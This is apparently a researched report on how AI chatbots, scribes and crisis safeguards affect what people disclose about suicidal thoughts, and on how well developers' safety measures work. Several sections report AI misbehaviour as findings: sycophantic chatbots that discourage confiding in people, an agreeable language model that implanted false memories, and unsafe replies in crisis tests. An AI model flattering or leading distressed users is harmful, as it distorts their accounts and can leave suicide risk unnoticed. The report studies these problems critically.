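The best-known experiment on how AI changes disclosure predates today's chatbots. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview. The interviewer was an animated woman on a screen who asked questions aloud, nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer program controlled her. They told the others that a person in another room controlled her and could see and hear them. They independently varied who really controlled her, to separate the effect of participants' beliefs from that of her behaviour.

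Participants who believed they were talking to a program scored lower on a scale of fear of being judged than those who believed a person controlled the interviewer (16.54 against 18.61). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to present oneself favourably (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a person or a program actually controlled the interviewer made no significant difference to either score.

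These differences are modest. The paper gives a standardised difference of 0.75 for fear, but its averages and standard errors imply about half that. The researchers also excluded 85 people, at least 64 of them because they gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards who had controlled the interviewer. Excluding people after the interview weakens the random assignment, since those who doubted what they were told about the interviewer may have differed from those who believed it.

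The researchers measured how people felt about disclosing but not what they disclosed. There is some evidence on behaviour, though. Peart and colleagues note that people who believed a virtual interviewer was automated also displayed sadness more intensely. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people disclosed more personal information in computer questionnaires than through traditional methods, and a 1973 study in which people answered a computer more honestly about suicidal thoughts. They also cite a study in which patients who repeatedly talked to a virtual human became more concerned with giving acceptable answers, while users of a text-based system became less concerned. If that holds generally, a typed chatbot may keep its advantage longer than an animated one.

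The benefit seems to depend on people believing that nobody is judging their answers as they give them. One participant who thought people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." But Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people answer sensitive questions more honestly when they write down their answers and seal them in an envelope, even though they know somebody will read them later. A clinic could similarly have patients answer questions about suicide on a computer before an appointment, and the clinician could read the answers once they have finished. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no clinician reading the answers, so the disclosure may not reach anyone.

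### Telling the chatbot and nobody else

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist, a close friend, and her parents, who had taken her in and were trying to help, did not know how serious her condition was. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the friend asked to look at her laptop months later and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. She mostly used it for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes and editing cover letters, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry and told it about her suicidal thoughts.

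ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact the 988 line, although her prompt, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*, had told it not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. Advice to find a therapist was of little use to her because she already had one and wasn't telling them the truth. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said they called for exploring why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and thought ChatGPT should have helped her find a way to do so.

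Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and that her daughter might be alive today. She could be right, but a single case can't establish it. Suicide rarely has one cause, and even before ChatGPT was available, more than a third of people with suicidal thoughts hid them from clinicians. Rottenberg's instruction to keep everything private suggests that she wanted secrecy from the start. Reiley says her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling, and shame might have kept her silent even without the chatbot. OpenAI told NPR that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments.

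An experiment on much less serious problems offers some support for Reiley's general idea. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters, such as relationships and careers, with a chatbot every other day. One chatbot agreed with the user, another was neutral, and the third challenged the user's views. The fourth group used no chatbot.

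At the end of the study, the researchers compared how inclined participants were to seek advice from close friends or family and from the chatbot. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one, though participants in every group could still prefer people to AI. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small (standardised differences of about 0.2), and because the comparison is between two chatbots, it doesn't show the effect of using a chatbot compared with using none.

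Another of their experiments suggests a possible reason patients stay silent. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 participants thought about discussing the same problem with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. The researchers did not test whether the same thing happens with suicidal thoughts, but if it does, a patient could arrive at therapy feeling that a chatbot conversation the night before had already dealt with them.

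Other findings are compatible with a shift toward chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice were more comfortable asking it than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which heavier daily users reported more loneliness and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

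### What the clinician misses

When patients save their most serious disclosures for a chatbot, a clinician's "no suicidal thoughts reported" becomes less reassuring. Suppose a share $p$ of patients have suicidal thoughts, a share $h$ of those patients deny them, and nobody else claims to have them. The probability that a patient who denies suicidal thoughts really has them is

$$P(\text{thoughts} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)}$$

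If 20% of a therapist's patients have suicidal thoughts and 37% of those patients deny them, about 8.5% of all denials are false. If confiding in chatbots raised the share who deny them to 50%, about 11% of denials would be false. The 50% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured such a change. The therapist couldn't notice the increase, because a false denial sounds the same as a true one.

The clinician also loses details. A patient may tell the clinician about "dark thoughts sometimes" but tell only the chatbot that the thoughts come every Sunday night after a phone call with an ex-husband. The safety plan will then leave out the most useful warning sign. The clinician may also mistake the patient's calm for improvement when it is partly relief from a two-hour chat with the chatbot the night before. Most young users in the survey by McBain and colleagues had told nobody that they used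 AI for mental health advice, so many clinicians won't know to ask about these conversations.

### How replies can change the account

A listener influences what a speaker says next, and sometimes what the speaker remembers. The clearest evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses, not therapy. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent video of a shop robbery. Some then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions from a written survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot based on a language model.

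Five of the questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers had left their car, although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the language model to agree with the participant's answers. If someone said yes, it confirmed that there had been a camera, added details about what it might have filmed and praised the person's attention. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real:

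| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without the confirmation and praise, so agreement probably accounts for most of the ten-point gap on the first day. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who answered no questions. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, with 180 participants, in which a chatbot that slipped false details into a conversation also increased false memories.

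Both experiments used chatbots that researchers had set up to mislead, and neither concerned therapy. A robbery seen once on video is also a poor substitute for a bad week in someone's own life, which they know far better. In therapy, though, nobody can check the account against a recording of the event.

Suggestion can also create false memories of a person's own life. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies, with 423 participants, in which researchers suggested an invented event from the person's past. About 30% came to remember it. The figure rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details, the person had to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. People made the suggestions in these studies, but a chatbot with notes from months of earlier chats could also draw on personal details, and a user looking for the origin of their distress may ask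 it to guide them through imagined childhood scenes. Experiments should test whether chatbots have a similar effect under these conditions.

The wording of a question makes some answers easier to give than others. With suicidal thoughts, this is probably a more common problem than false memories. In a classic experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on whether the question used "hit", "bumped" or another verb. NHS England discourages questions that invite a "no" for the same reason.

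### One bad week, three interviewers

Suppose a teaching assistant has slept badly and snapped at her son. On Wednesday she sat on a bench outside the school for an hour and didn't go in. While she was there, she thought her family would manage better without her. She has told nobody about that thought, and she leaves it out each time she describes the week to three interviewers.

A neutral interviewer asks what was going through her mind on the bench. The question doesn't suggest an answer, so she has to supply one. After a pause, she says her family might be better off without her. The interviewer asks whether she has had thoughts of suicide, and she says she has, but she has no plan. The next clinician will learn about her suicidal ideation and about a time and place it got worse.

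An interviewer who uses leading questions asks a patient whether the pressure at work had become too much. Work has been hard, so she says yes, and the next questions are about her workload and her manager. She leaves with a convincing account of burnout, and if she repeats it to her doctor, the doctor may write a note for two weeks off work. Leading questions can also result in overstated risk. Someone who meant only that she couldn't face a noisy classroom might answer yes to "So you felt you couldn't go on?"

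An agreeable interviewer tells her anyone would need a break after a week like that and she was right to look after herself. She feels better and asks for help with a message to the head teacher, and neither of them mentions the bench again.

The patient told the truth in all three conversations, but only the neutral interviewer found out that she was thinking about suicide. Asking her directly about suicide was not leading, because she could just as easily have said no.

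Chatbots often resemble the agreeable interviewer. The model Judd and colleagues tested, for example, seldom invited the client to say more. Whiteside told NPR that she would ask a suicidal client what the thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came and what happened just before it. A chatbot that immediately offers six coping strategies gets none of this information.

A chatbot may also supply the words a patient later uses with a doctor. If the teaching assistant asks a chatbot to summarise her week for an appointment, and it describes the week as burnout, she may adopt the term because it sounds more respectable than what she was thinking on the bench. This seems likely, but the experiments on memory and leading questions don't show how often it happens.

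### When software records the session

An AI scribe could have the opposite effect from the virtual interviewer, since it adds a listener to a conversation the patient expected to be private. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had experience with scribes. Seven suspected that some patients had held back because of the scribe, or described patients who wanted it off. One patient refused the scribe even though his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anybody else to form an opinion of him.

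Some of the doctors left the scribe off when they expected a very sensitive appointment. This protects the patient, but it also means data from everyday scribe use may include few of the conversations where recording matters most.

These are doctors' impressions, and a doctor can't know what a patient decided not to say. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 54 patients at an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*. Sixteen (29.6%) agreed that they would be less open about their concerns if AI was listening, and 24 (44.4%) disagreed. With so few respondents, the true share who would be less open could easily be anywhere from 19% to 43%. Fracture patients also usually have less to hide than patients with suicidal thoughts, so the results may not apply to therapy.

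Larger shares of patients say they are comfortable with scribes. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 74.8% said so, although 59.2% did not want the company behind the scribe to have their data. Family Therapy Magazine's *When the Chart Is Watching Back* reports that two thirds of responding patients were comfortable when Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, introduced a scribe. Most patients in *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* also wanted to continue using one, but most of them were aged 70 or over, and the survey did not ask about privacy or trust. Comfort is also a poor measure of candour, because a patient who is happy with the scribe can still leave out suicidal thoughts.

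Evidence from psychiatry is even thinner. In the simulated consultations that Bokhari and colleagues studied, only two of eight psychiatrists said they had asked permission to record. The actor who played a patient with schizophrenia said such a patient might well refuse. Another actor played a patient with depression who worried that her in-laws would find out she had seen a psychiatrist. One psychiatrist had begun to describe the patient's behaviour aloud so that the scribe would capture it, for instance by saying "I can see that you're fidgeting". A real patient might become self-conscious and hide the signs the psychiatrist was looking for.

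Scribes may also make patients more open. One Toronto doctor said patients with mental health problems felt more heard when the doctor wasn't typing. Handwritten notes can also inhibit people. In *Pursuit of Digital Innovation in Psychiatric Data Handling Practices in Ireland*, psychiatrists reported that some patients grew uncomfortable and spoke less freely when they saw their clinician taking notes. Some clinicians kept a second, private set of notes for the most confidential information.

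A scribe could therefore make patients more or less candid overall. A good test would randomly assign therapy patients to sessions with or without one, then ask them anonymously what they had left out. Until someone does this, it is sensible to follow the advice in *Transforming Psychiatric Documentation* (Buckley, 2026), which tells psychiatrists to get explicit permission and to let patients know they can have the scribe turned off at any time.

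### When someone may read the chat

A chatbot that can alert other people has some of the power that makes patients wary of clinicians. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that lets an adult user name someone for the company to notify in a crisis. NPR reports that if the software detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify this contact, and a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If they find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but no chat transcript.

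This may bring help to someone who would otherwise have told only the chatbot, but it could also make some users more guarded. Gratch and colleagues found that people feared judgement more when they believed somebody was watching, although a live listener is more intrusive than staff who might review a message later. Users who fear an unneeded police visit may write less openly even if the company has no plan to call the police. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, avoiding hospital was the most prominent reason for hiding symptoms. Creators often suggested that they regretted being honest with a clinician who then had them admitted. Their viewers may decide to say less even if they have never had that experience.

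Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that nothing stops a user from opening another account without a trusted contact. A user who wants to avoid monitoring could also switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. If the people in greatest danger are the most likely to switch, a company could see fewer crises in its data while the number of people in crisis stays the same.

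Chat logs can be less private than they feel. Rottenberg had asked for secrecy, but after her death her friend, her mother, journalists and a psychologist read what she had written. Other users might worry that a partner who knows the password will read their messages, or that the other side in a custody case will ask for them. Conversations with a therapist have special legal protection in many places, but chats with a general-purpose chatbot usually don't. Someone who knows this might leave out suicidal thoughts, particularly if they fear losing their children. The studies of monitoring and concealment described here did not test whether fear of legal use changes what people type.

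Secrecy about the rules probably makes this fear worse. The student who didn't know her state's reporting laws held back because she couldn't predict what her counsellor would do. The TikTok study proposes that clinicians and patients agree in advance on when the patient would need to go to hospital. A chatbot company could tell users, before any crisis, who may read their messages and what would lead to a call.

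## Safeguards and their measured effect

Developers can make a chatbot safer for people in crisis by training the model to respond better, or by adding software that detects signs of danger and intervenes. Most large companies do both. Some also involve other people, such as a parent or a friend the user has chosen.

### How a layered safeguard works

Suppose a man spends an evening asking a chatbot about redundancy pay and mentions that he has found a new home for his dog. An hour later he writes, "I'm so done with all this." A layered safeguard would handle that message in four steps:

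1. A safety classifier reads the message together with the earlier conversation. "So done" is an everyday complaint, but giving away a pet can be a warning sign, so the classifier flags the message.
2. A second model checks the flag for innocent explanations, such as a figure of speech, a past crisis or an academic question.
3. If the second model confirms the flag, the software adds a written protocol to the chatbot's instructions before it replies. This signal is ambiguous, so the protocol tells the chatbot to ask the man what he means before it treats the situation as an emergency.
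4. If his answer suggests serious danger, a human takes over, where one is available.

The second step is meant to remove false alarms. If the check keeps a share $a$ of the correct flags and a share $b$ of the false ones, then

$$Se = a \cdot Se_1, \qquad 1-Sp = b\,(1-Sp_1)$$

where $Se_1$ and $Sp_1$ are the classifier's own sensitivity and specificity. A good check has $a$ close to 1 and $b$ close to 0.

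In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) measured both steps on single messages. In a sample from NVIDIA's dataset, the check removed 84% of the false alarms and lost about 1% of the correct flags. At a base rate of 2%, this would raise the positive predictive value from 0.15 to 0.53. On Reddit posts about mental health, it removed about 21% of the false alarms, which would raise the value from 0.19 to 0.23. The check probably clears jokes and academic questions easily but has trouble clearing messages from people who are miserable but not suicidal.

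The third step matters because recognition alone often doesn't improve the reply. Goel and colleagues found that a clinician-informed protocol improved replies far more than a label did. Adding the protocol just before the reply may also help in long chats, where restating the instructions restored much of the accuracy models had lost.

Companies handle sensitive conversations differently. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy for Gemini in early 2026 was to redirect a user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI began testing a different approach in September 2025. Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said the system may pass a sensitive message to a model designed to handle it with more care, then switch back (quoted in Willison, 2025).

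### A test of the first three steps

Areias and colleagues also tested the whole layer, without a human at the end. A language model played 200 patients, with stories based on real Reddit posts, and talked to GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. When the layer confirmed a danger, the conversation continued in two versions, one with the protocol guiding the chatbot and one without it.

This produced 662 different conversations. Five licensed US psychologists read them without being told about the comparison, and at least one psychologist saw a risk of self-harm or of harm to others in 499. They then judged whether the chatbot's escalation, its move to a crisis response, suited the danger. The table gives the estimated probability that it did, with 95% credible intervals:

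| Model | Without the layer | With the layer | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% (14.0 to 44.7) | 87.5% (66.0 to 96.0) | 59.2 (39.3 to 73.5) |
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% (27.9 to 85.9) | 88.5% (68.6 to 96.7) | 25.6 (7.2 to 50.0) |

The layer helped the weaker model much more, and both models ended up at about the same level. The intervals are wide partly because the psychologists often disagreed about what a suitable response was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43), but the increases are too large to be chance.

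The estimated probability of over-escalation rose from 6.5% to 8.1% for Qwen and from 3.9% to 5.2% for GPT-5-chat. Neither change was statistically meaningful, but the intervals allow for increases of up to 10 points for Qwen and 7 for GPT-5-chat. These figures cover only conversations in which a psychologist saw a risk. The layer wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe conversations, and nobody graded how the chatbot then treated those users. These false alarms all appear to have been about harm to others, since the layer never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm. But that part of the test had only 136 safe conversations, so the true false-alarm rate for self-harm could be about 2%. If 2% of conversations involved self-harm, more than half of the self-harm flags could be wrong.

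The layer was weaker on timing. In 21% of the risky conversations, it reacted at least two turns later than the first psychologist, and it missed 8% altogether. The median conversation had only 13 turns, so the test provides little evidence about chats that run for hundreds.

Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, the company behind MindEval and the study's funder. The company paid the tenth, at the University of Virginia, as a scientific adviser. Outside psychologists graded the replies, which strengthens the study, but the protocol and the grading guide had much the same requirements. The result is good evidence that a protocol changes what a chatbot writes, but tests with simulated patients can't show whether anyone is safer afterwards.

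### What developers report about newer models

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised its score on difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania from 27% to 93%. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Later scores have gone down as well as up:

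| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, delusions, psychosis and mania | GPT-5, August 2025: 27% | GPT-5, October 2025: 93% |
| OpenAI, the same category, measured again | GPT-5, October 2025: 94% | GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025: 88% |
| OpenAI, simulated self-harm conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026: 97% | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026: 90% |
| Anthropic, suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% |
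| Anthropic, the same category, updated graders | Claude Opus 4.6: 64% | Claude Mythos Preview: 94% |

OpenAI reported both declines, the November 2025 one in its system card for GPT-5.1 and the August 2026 one in *GPT-5.6* (2026). In the August test, another model plays a user who keeps pushing for an unsafe reply, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that follow OpenAI's rules. The share that broke them rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression but says it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

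OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. This is the right kind of test for a known weakness, missing hints that are scattered across messages.

Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the 94% and attributes the rise to updated graders. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but scored 22 points lower, probably because the test had become stricter. The two Anthropic rows therefore shouldn't be read as one trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's website. Another company's therapy app built on the same model would not automatically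 get that fix.

In one of its harder tests, Anthropic had Claude continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles. In a similar test on sycophancy, it changed course appropriately in only 10%. That score may be lower partly because some of the conversations hadn't gone wrong, but Anthropic attributes it to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. A model can therefore recover well from a poor reply about suicide and still go along with a user's false belief.

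All these scores come from tests that the companies designed using cases that were difficult for their earlier models, so they don't measure how often a typical user gets a bad reply. Language models also did most of the grading. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies, they found 39% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The automated test implied about 90% fewer failures than the August version of GPT-5. The baselines differ, but the clinicians' result is a reason to doubt that a score of 93% means the problem is nearly solved.

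Outside tests support some of the reported progress. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers posing as teenagers signalled self-harm, and kept to its position when they pushed back. The organisation still advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health support, because it can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. Peart and colleagues found the largest gap between a company's scores and an outside standard: GPT-5.5 met their support workers' standard in 3% of conversations with scattered cues, a few weeks after OpenAI had reported better handling of risk that emerges gradually. Much of the difference may come from what the tests count. OpenAI's usual score checks whether a reply breaks any rules, so a reply that helps with a budget but ignores the user's distress may still pass.

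### Banners, alerts and age checks

Product measures don't depend entirely on the model's choice of words. The table covers the main ones in ChatGPT and Claude:

| Measure | What triggers it | Who is told | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | A classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Only the user | Tests of when it appears, none of whether users seek help |
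| Parental alert (ChatGPT) | Signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account | The parent or guardian | No outcome data |
| Trusted Contact (ChatGPT) | Software, then a human reviewer, finds a serious concern about suicide | The user, then the chosen contact | No outcome data |
| Age prediction (ChatGPT) | The system knows or predicts that a user is under 18 | Not necessarily anyone | Scores for the replies, none for the effect on teenagers |
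| Break reminder (ChatGPT) | Extended use | Only the user | No outcome data |

Claude's banner also appears for fiction about suicide, so it will reach some people who disguise their own suicidal thoughts as a story, but it will also interrupt some novelists. It links to helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services. According to Anthropic, users may also see a digital safety plan they can fill in themselves.

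Trusted Contact is the most elaborate measure. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the contact must be an adult and must accept the invitation within a week, and that OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that reviewers see the conversation for this purpose only if ChatGPT has first warned the user that it may notify the contact. It also states that the feature is not an emergency service.

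Human review should prevent many false alarms from reaching a friend or parent, but it also delays the message, and the contact may be asleep when it arrives. The feature covers only people who set it up in advance, and someone who feels like a burden may be the least willing to do so. Judging how well it works would require OpenAI to publish how many users enrol, how many alerts it sends, how quickly contacts respond and what users think of it afterwards.

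Some dangers emerge over several chats, so OpenAI has added "safety summaries", temporary notes about earlier warning signs, to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests spanning several chats. It gives no starting level, so it is unclear how many failures remained. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which means some contain mistakes, and a false note could make ChatGPT treat a later, harmless chat as dangerous.

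Age checks can miss teenagers who lie about their age and can mistake adults for children. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it predicts are minors, for instance on eating disorders, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81% in the company's under-18 tests and the previous model scored 64%. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. This keeps some teenagers away from a product that isn't meant for them, but a 15-year-old who mentions their age while disclosing suicidal thoughts could lose access to the chatbot they were confiding in, and might then turn to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

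ChatGPT's break reminder suggests a pause but doesn't limit the length of a session. It could help someone who has been going over the same worry for hours. But a break could leave a person in acute danger alone late at night unless the chatbot first helps them reach somebody.

### Can a human take over?

One proposed safeguard is for the chatbot to connect a suicidal user to a human instead of just giving them a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which a warm handoff worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But in early 2026 they knew of no AI company that connected users in a suicidal crisis directly to human support. Participants in their workshop, who included staff from AI companies, called the handoff a largely unsolved design problem.

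Capacity is one obstacle to sending users to human counsellors. By OpenAI's figure, 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which amounts to 150,000 people for every 100 million users. A half-hour conversation with each of them would take 75,000 hours a week, or full-time work for about 2,500 counsellors who each spend 30 hours a week in conversation. At that base rate, only about one in six flags from Verily's filter would be correct even with its best test results, so sending every flagged user to a counsellor could take about six times as many counsellors. Many users would decline, and a follow-up question from the chatbot would clear others. But a company that sends everyone it flags to public crisis lines would shift much of the extra work caused by its errors to services it doesn't run, and callers in immediate danger might wait longer.

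The second obstacle is geography. ThroughLine's network covers more than 170 countries, which leaves some with no listed service. Even where a line exists, it may close at night or not offer support in the caller's language. According to World Health Organization figures cited by Saltz and Leibowicz, 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, where mental health services are often scarce. Someone there may need help reaching a relative, a local clinic or a religious leader, which a fixed list of hotlines won't provide.

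Other users refuse outside help, some because they fear the police or hospitalization. Fear of the police is reasonable for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Others have already had a bad experience with a crisis service, and some, like Sophie Rottenberg, hide their condition even from their therapist and family. A company could override a refusal by calling emergency services, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Changing that policy might save some users but lead others to hide thoughts of self-harm.

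If a user refuses to call a hotline, repeating the number or ending the conversation gives them no further support. A better reply would ask what puts them off calling, suggest someone they trust more, and help them write a safety plan. Good evidence supports safety planning with a clinician, but a plan the user fills in alone may work less well, and no one will follow it up the next day unless the user has told another person.

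## How often harm occurs in real use, and what the tests can show

Nobody has measured how often chatbots harm people who turn to them in distress. In August 2026, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and their colleagues published a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of language-model chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), they listed 22 types of harm but found it unclear how often problems such as hallucination and sycophancy occur, or how much they affect users. Most available numbers measure something else, such as how many users mention suicide or how many replies fail a test.

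### People in need and people harmed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million people a week.

This is a measure of need. It counts what users write, whether ChatGPT then helps them, makes no difference or makes things worse. It could even rise for a good reason, if people came to trust ChatGPT enough to be honest with it. An estimate of harm needs two more numbers:

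$$H = N \cdot p \cdot f \cdot h$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $p$ the share who disclose suicidal plans or intent, $f$ the share of those who get an unsafe reply, and $h$ the extra chance of harm that an unsafe reply causes. OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate of $p$. The company has published only a relative change for $f$. After an update in October 2025, 65% fewer replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its rules. That could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.35 million people a week, the first would leave about 47,000 with a poor reply and the second about 4,700.

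The updated model followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but these were deliberately difficult cases, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate $f$. Nobody has a good estimate of $h$ either. The formula also leaves out people who are harmed without mentioning suicide, such as someone who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice.

Even $p$ is uncertain. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, they would make up a third of the 0.15%.

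### What users say

The Mental Health UK poll asked people directly about benefit and harm. About 740 of its 2,000 respondents had used a chatbot for their mental health, and they reported the following:

| Experience | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Found chatbots very or somewhat beneficial | 66% |
| Felt less alone | 27% |
| Got useful information on managing suicidal thoughts, including helplines | 21% |
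| Avoided a potential mental health crisis | 20% |
| Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Had symptoms of psychosis triggered or made worse | 11% |
| Felt more anxious or depressed | 11% |
| Had thoughts of suicide or self-harm triggered | 9% |

The 9% is roughly 67 people. If accurate, that rate would be alarming, and so would a much lower one, since even 2% of everyone who uses chatbots this way would be a very large number of people. But users can't know how they would have felt without the chatbot. They may blame it for depression that was already getting worse, or credit it for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

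The poll's psychosis figure looks too high. Bergson and colleagues found 28 affected patients in the records of 215,712, and although those records must have missed many cases, they are unlikely to have missed nearly all of them. Some respondents probably used the word loosely or ticked boxes carelessly, and careless answers inflate estimates of rare experiences more than common ones. However, the poll could not reach anyone who had died or was too ill to take part, which biases the figure downward.

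High user satisfaction is weak evidence of safety. Insel's *Chatbot Safety* cites a RAND survey in which 92.7% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found the advice somewhat or very helpful. But participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred sycophantic replies, so users may rate bad advice highly.

In a survey by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, 19% of therapists reported that children had received harmful mental health advice from AI (BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*). The survey doesn't show what share of children received such advice, because a therapist who has worked with fifty young people needs to hear of only one case to be counted in the 19%. Children who got good advice may also never have needed a therapist.

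### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

The most direct evidence on real use comes from Ash, a therapy chatbot made by the US company Slingshot AI. For *Beyond Simulations*, the company's researchers and two university colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. The chatbot itself should respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a separate safety classifier should also show a banner with crisis resources.

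A language model checked every session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it flagged a session that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read the session, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Sessions | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
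| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, and Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Confirmed, and Ash gave none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The September numbers are higher partly because a session went to the psychologists if it was flagged in just one of four readings. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

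The classifier missed 80 sessions, at least 15% of the flagged sessions with real signs of risk. The chatbot's replies made up for nearly all of these misses. One user invented a private code for their thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognized their meaning and gave crisis resources. People writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of such a case.

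All three failures concerned self-harm, not suicidal thoughts. In one session, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation just before leaving. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't mention a crisis line until two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without giving resources, although the user had received some a week earlier and received them again three days later. This user thanked Ash and said the urge had passed.

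That session may well have helped the user. The researchers judged Ash by whether it gave crisis resources, such as a phone number, regardless of how helpful the conversation was. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that there is little evidence that showing people a crisis line works. In the one study he knows of, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody checked whether they called.

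The failure rate depends heavily on what the three failures are divided by:

| Three failures as a share of | Number of sessions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in the sample | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Sessions the language model flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
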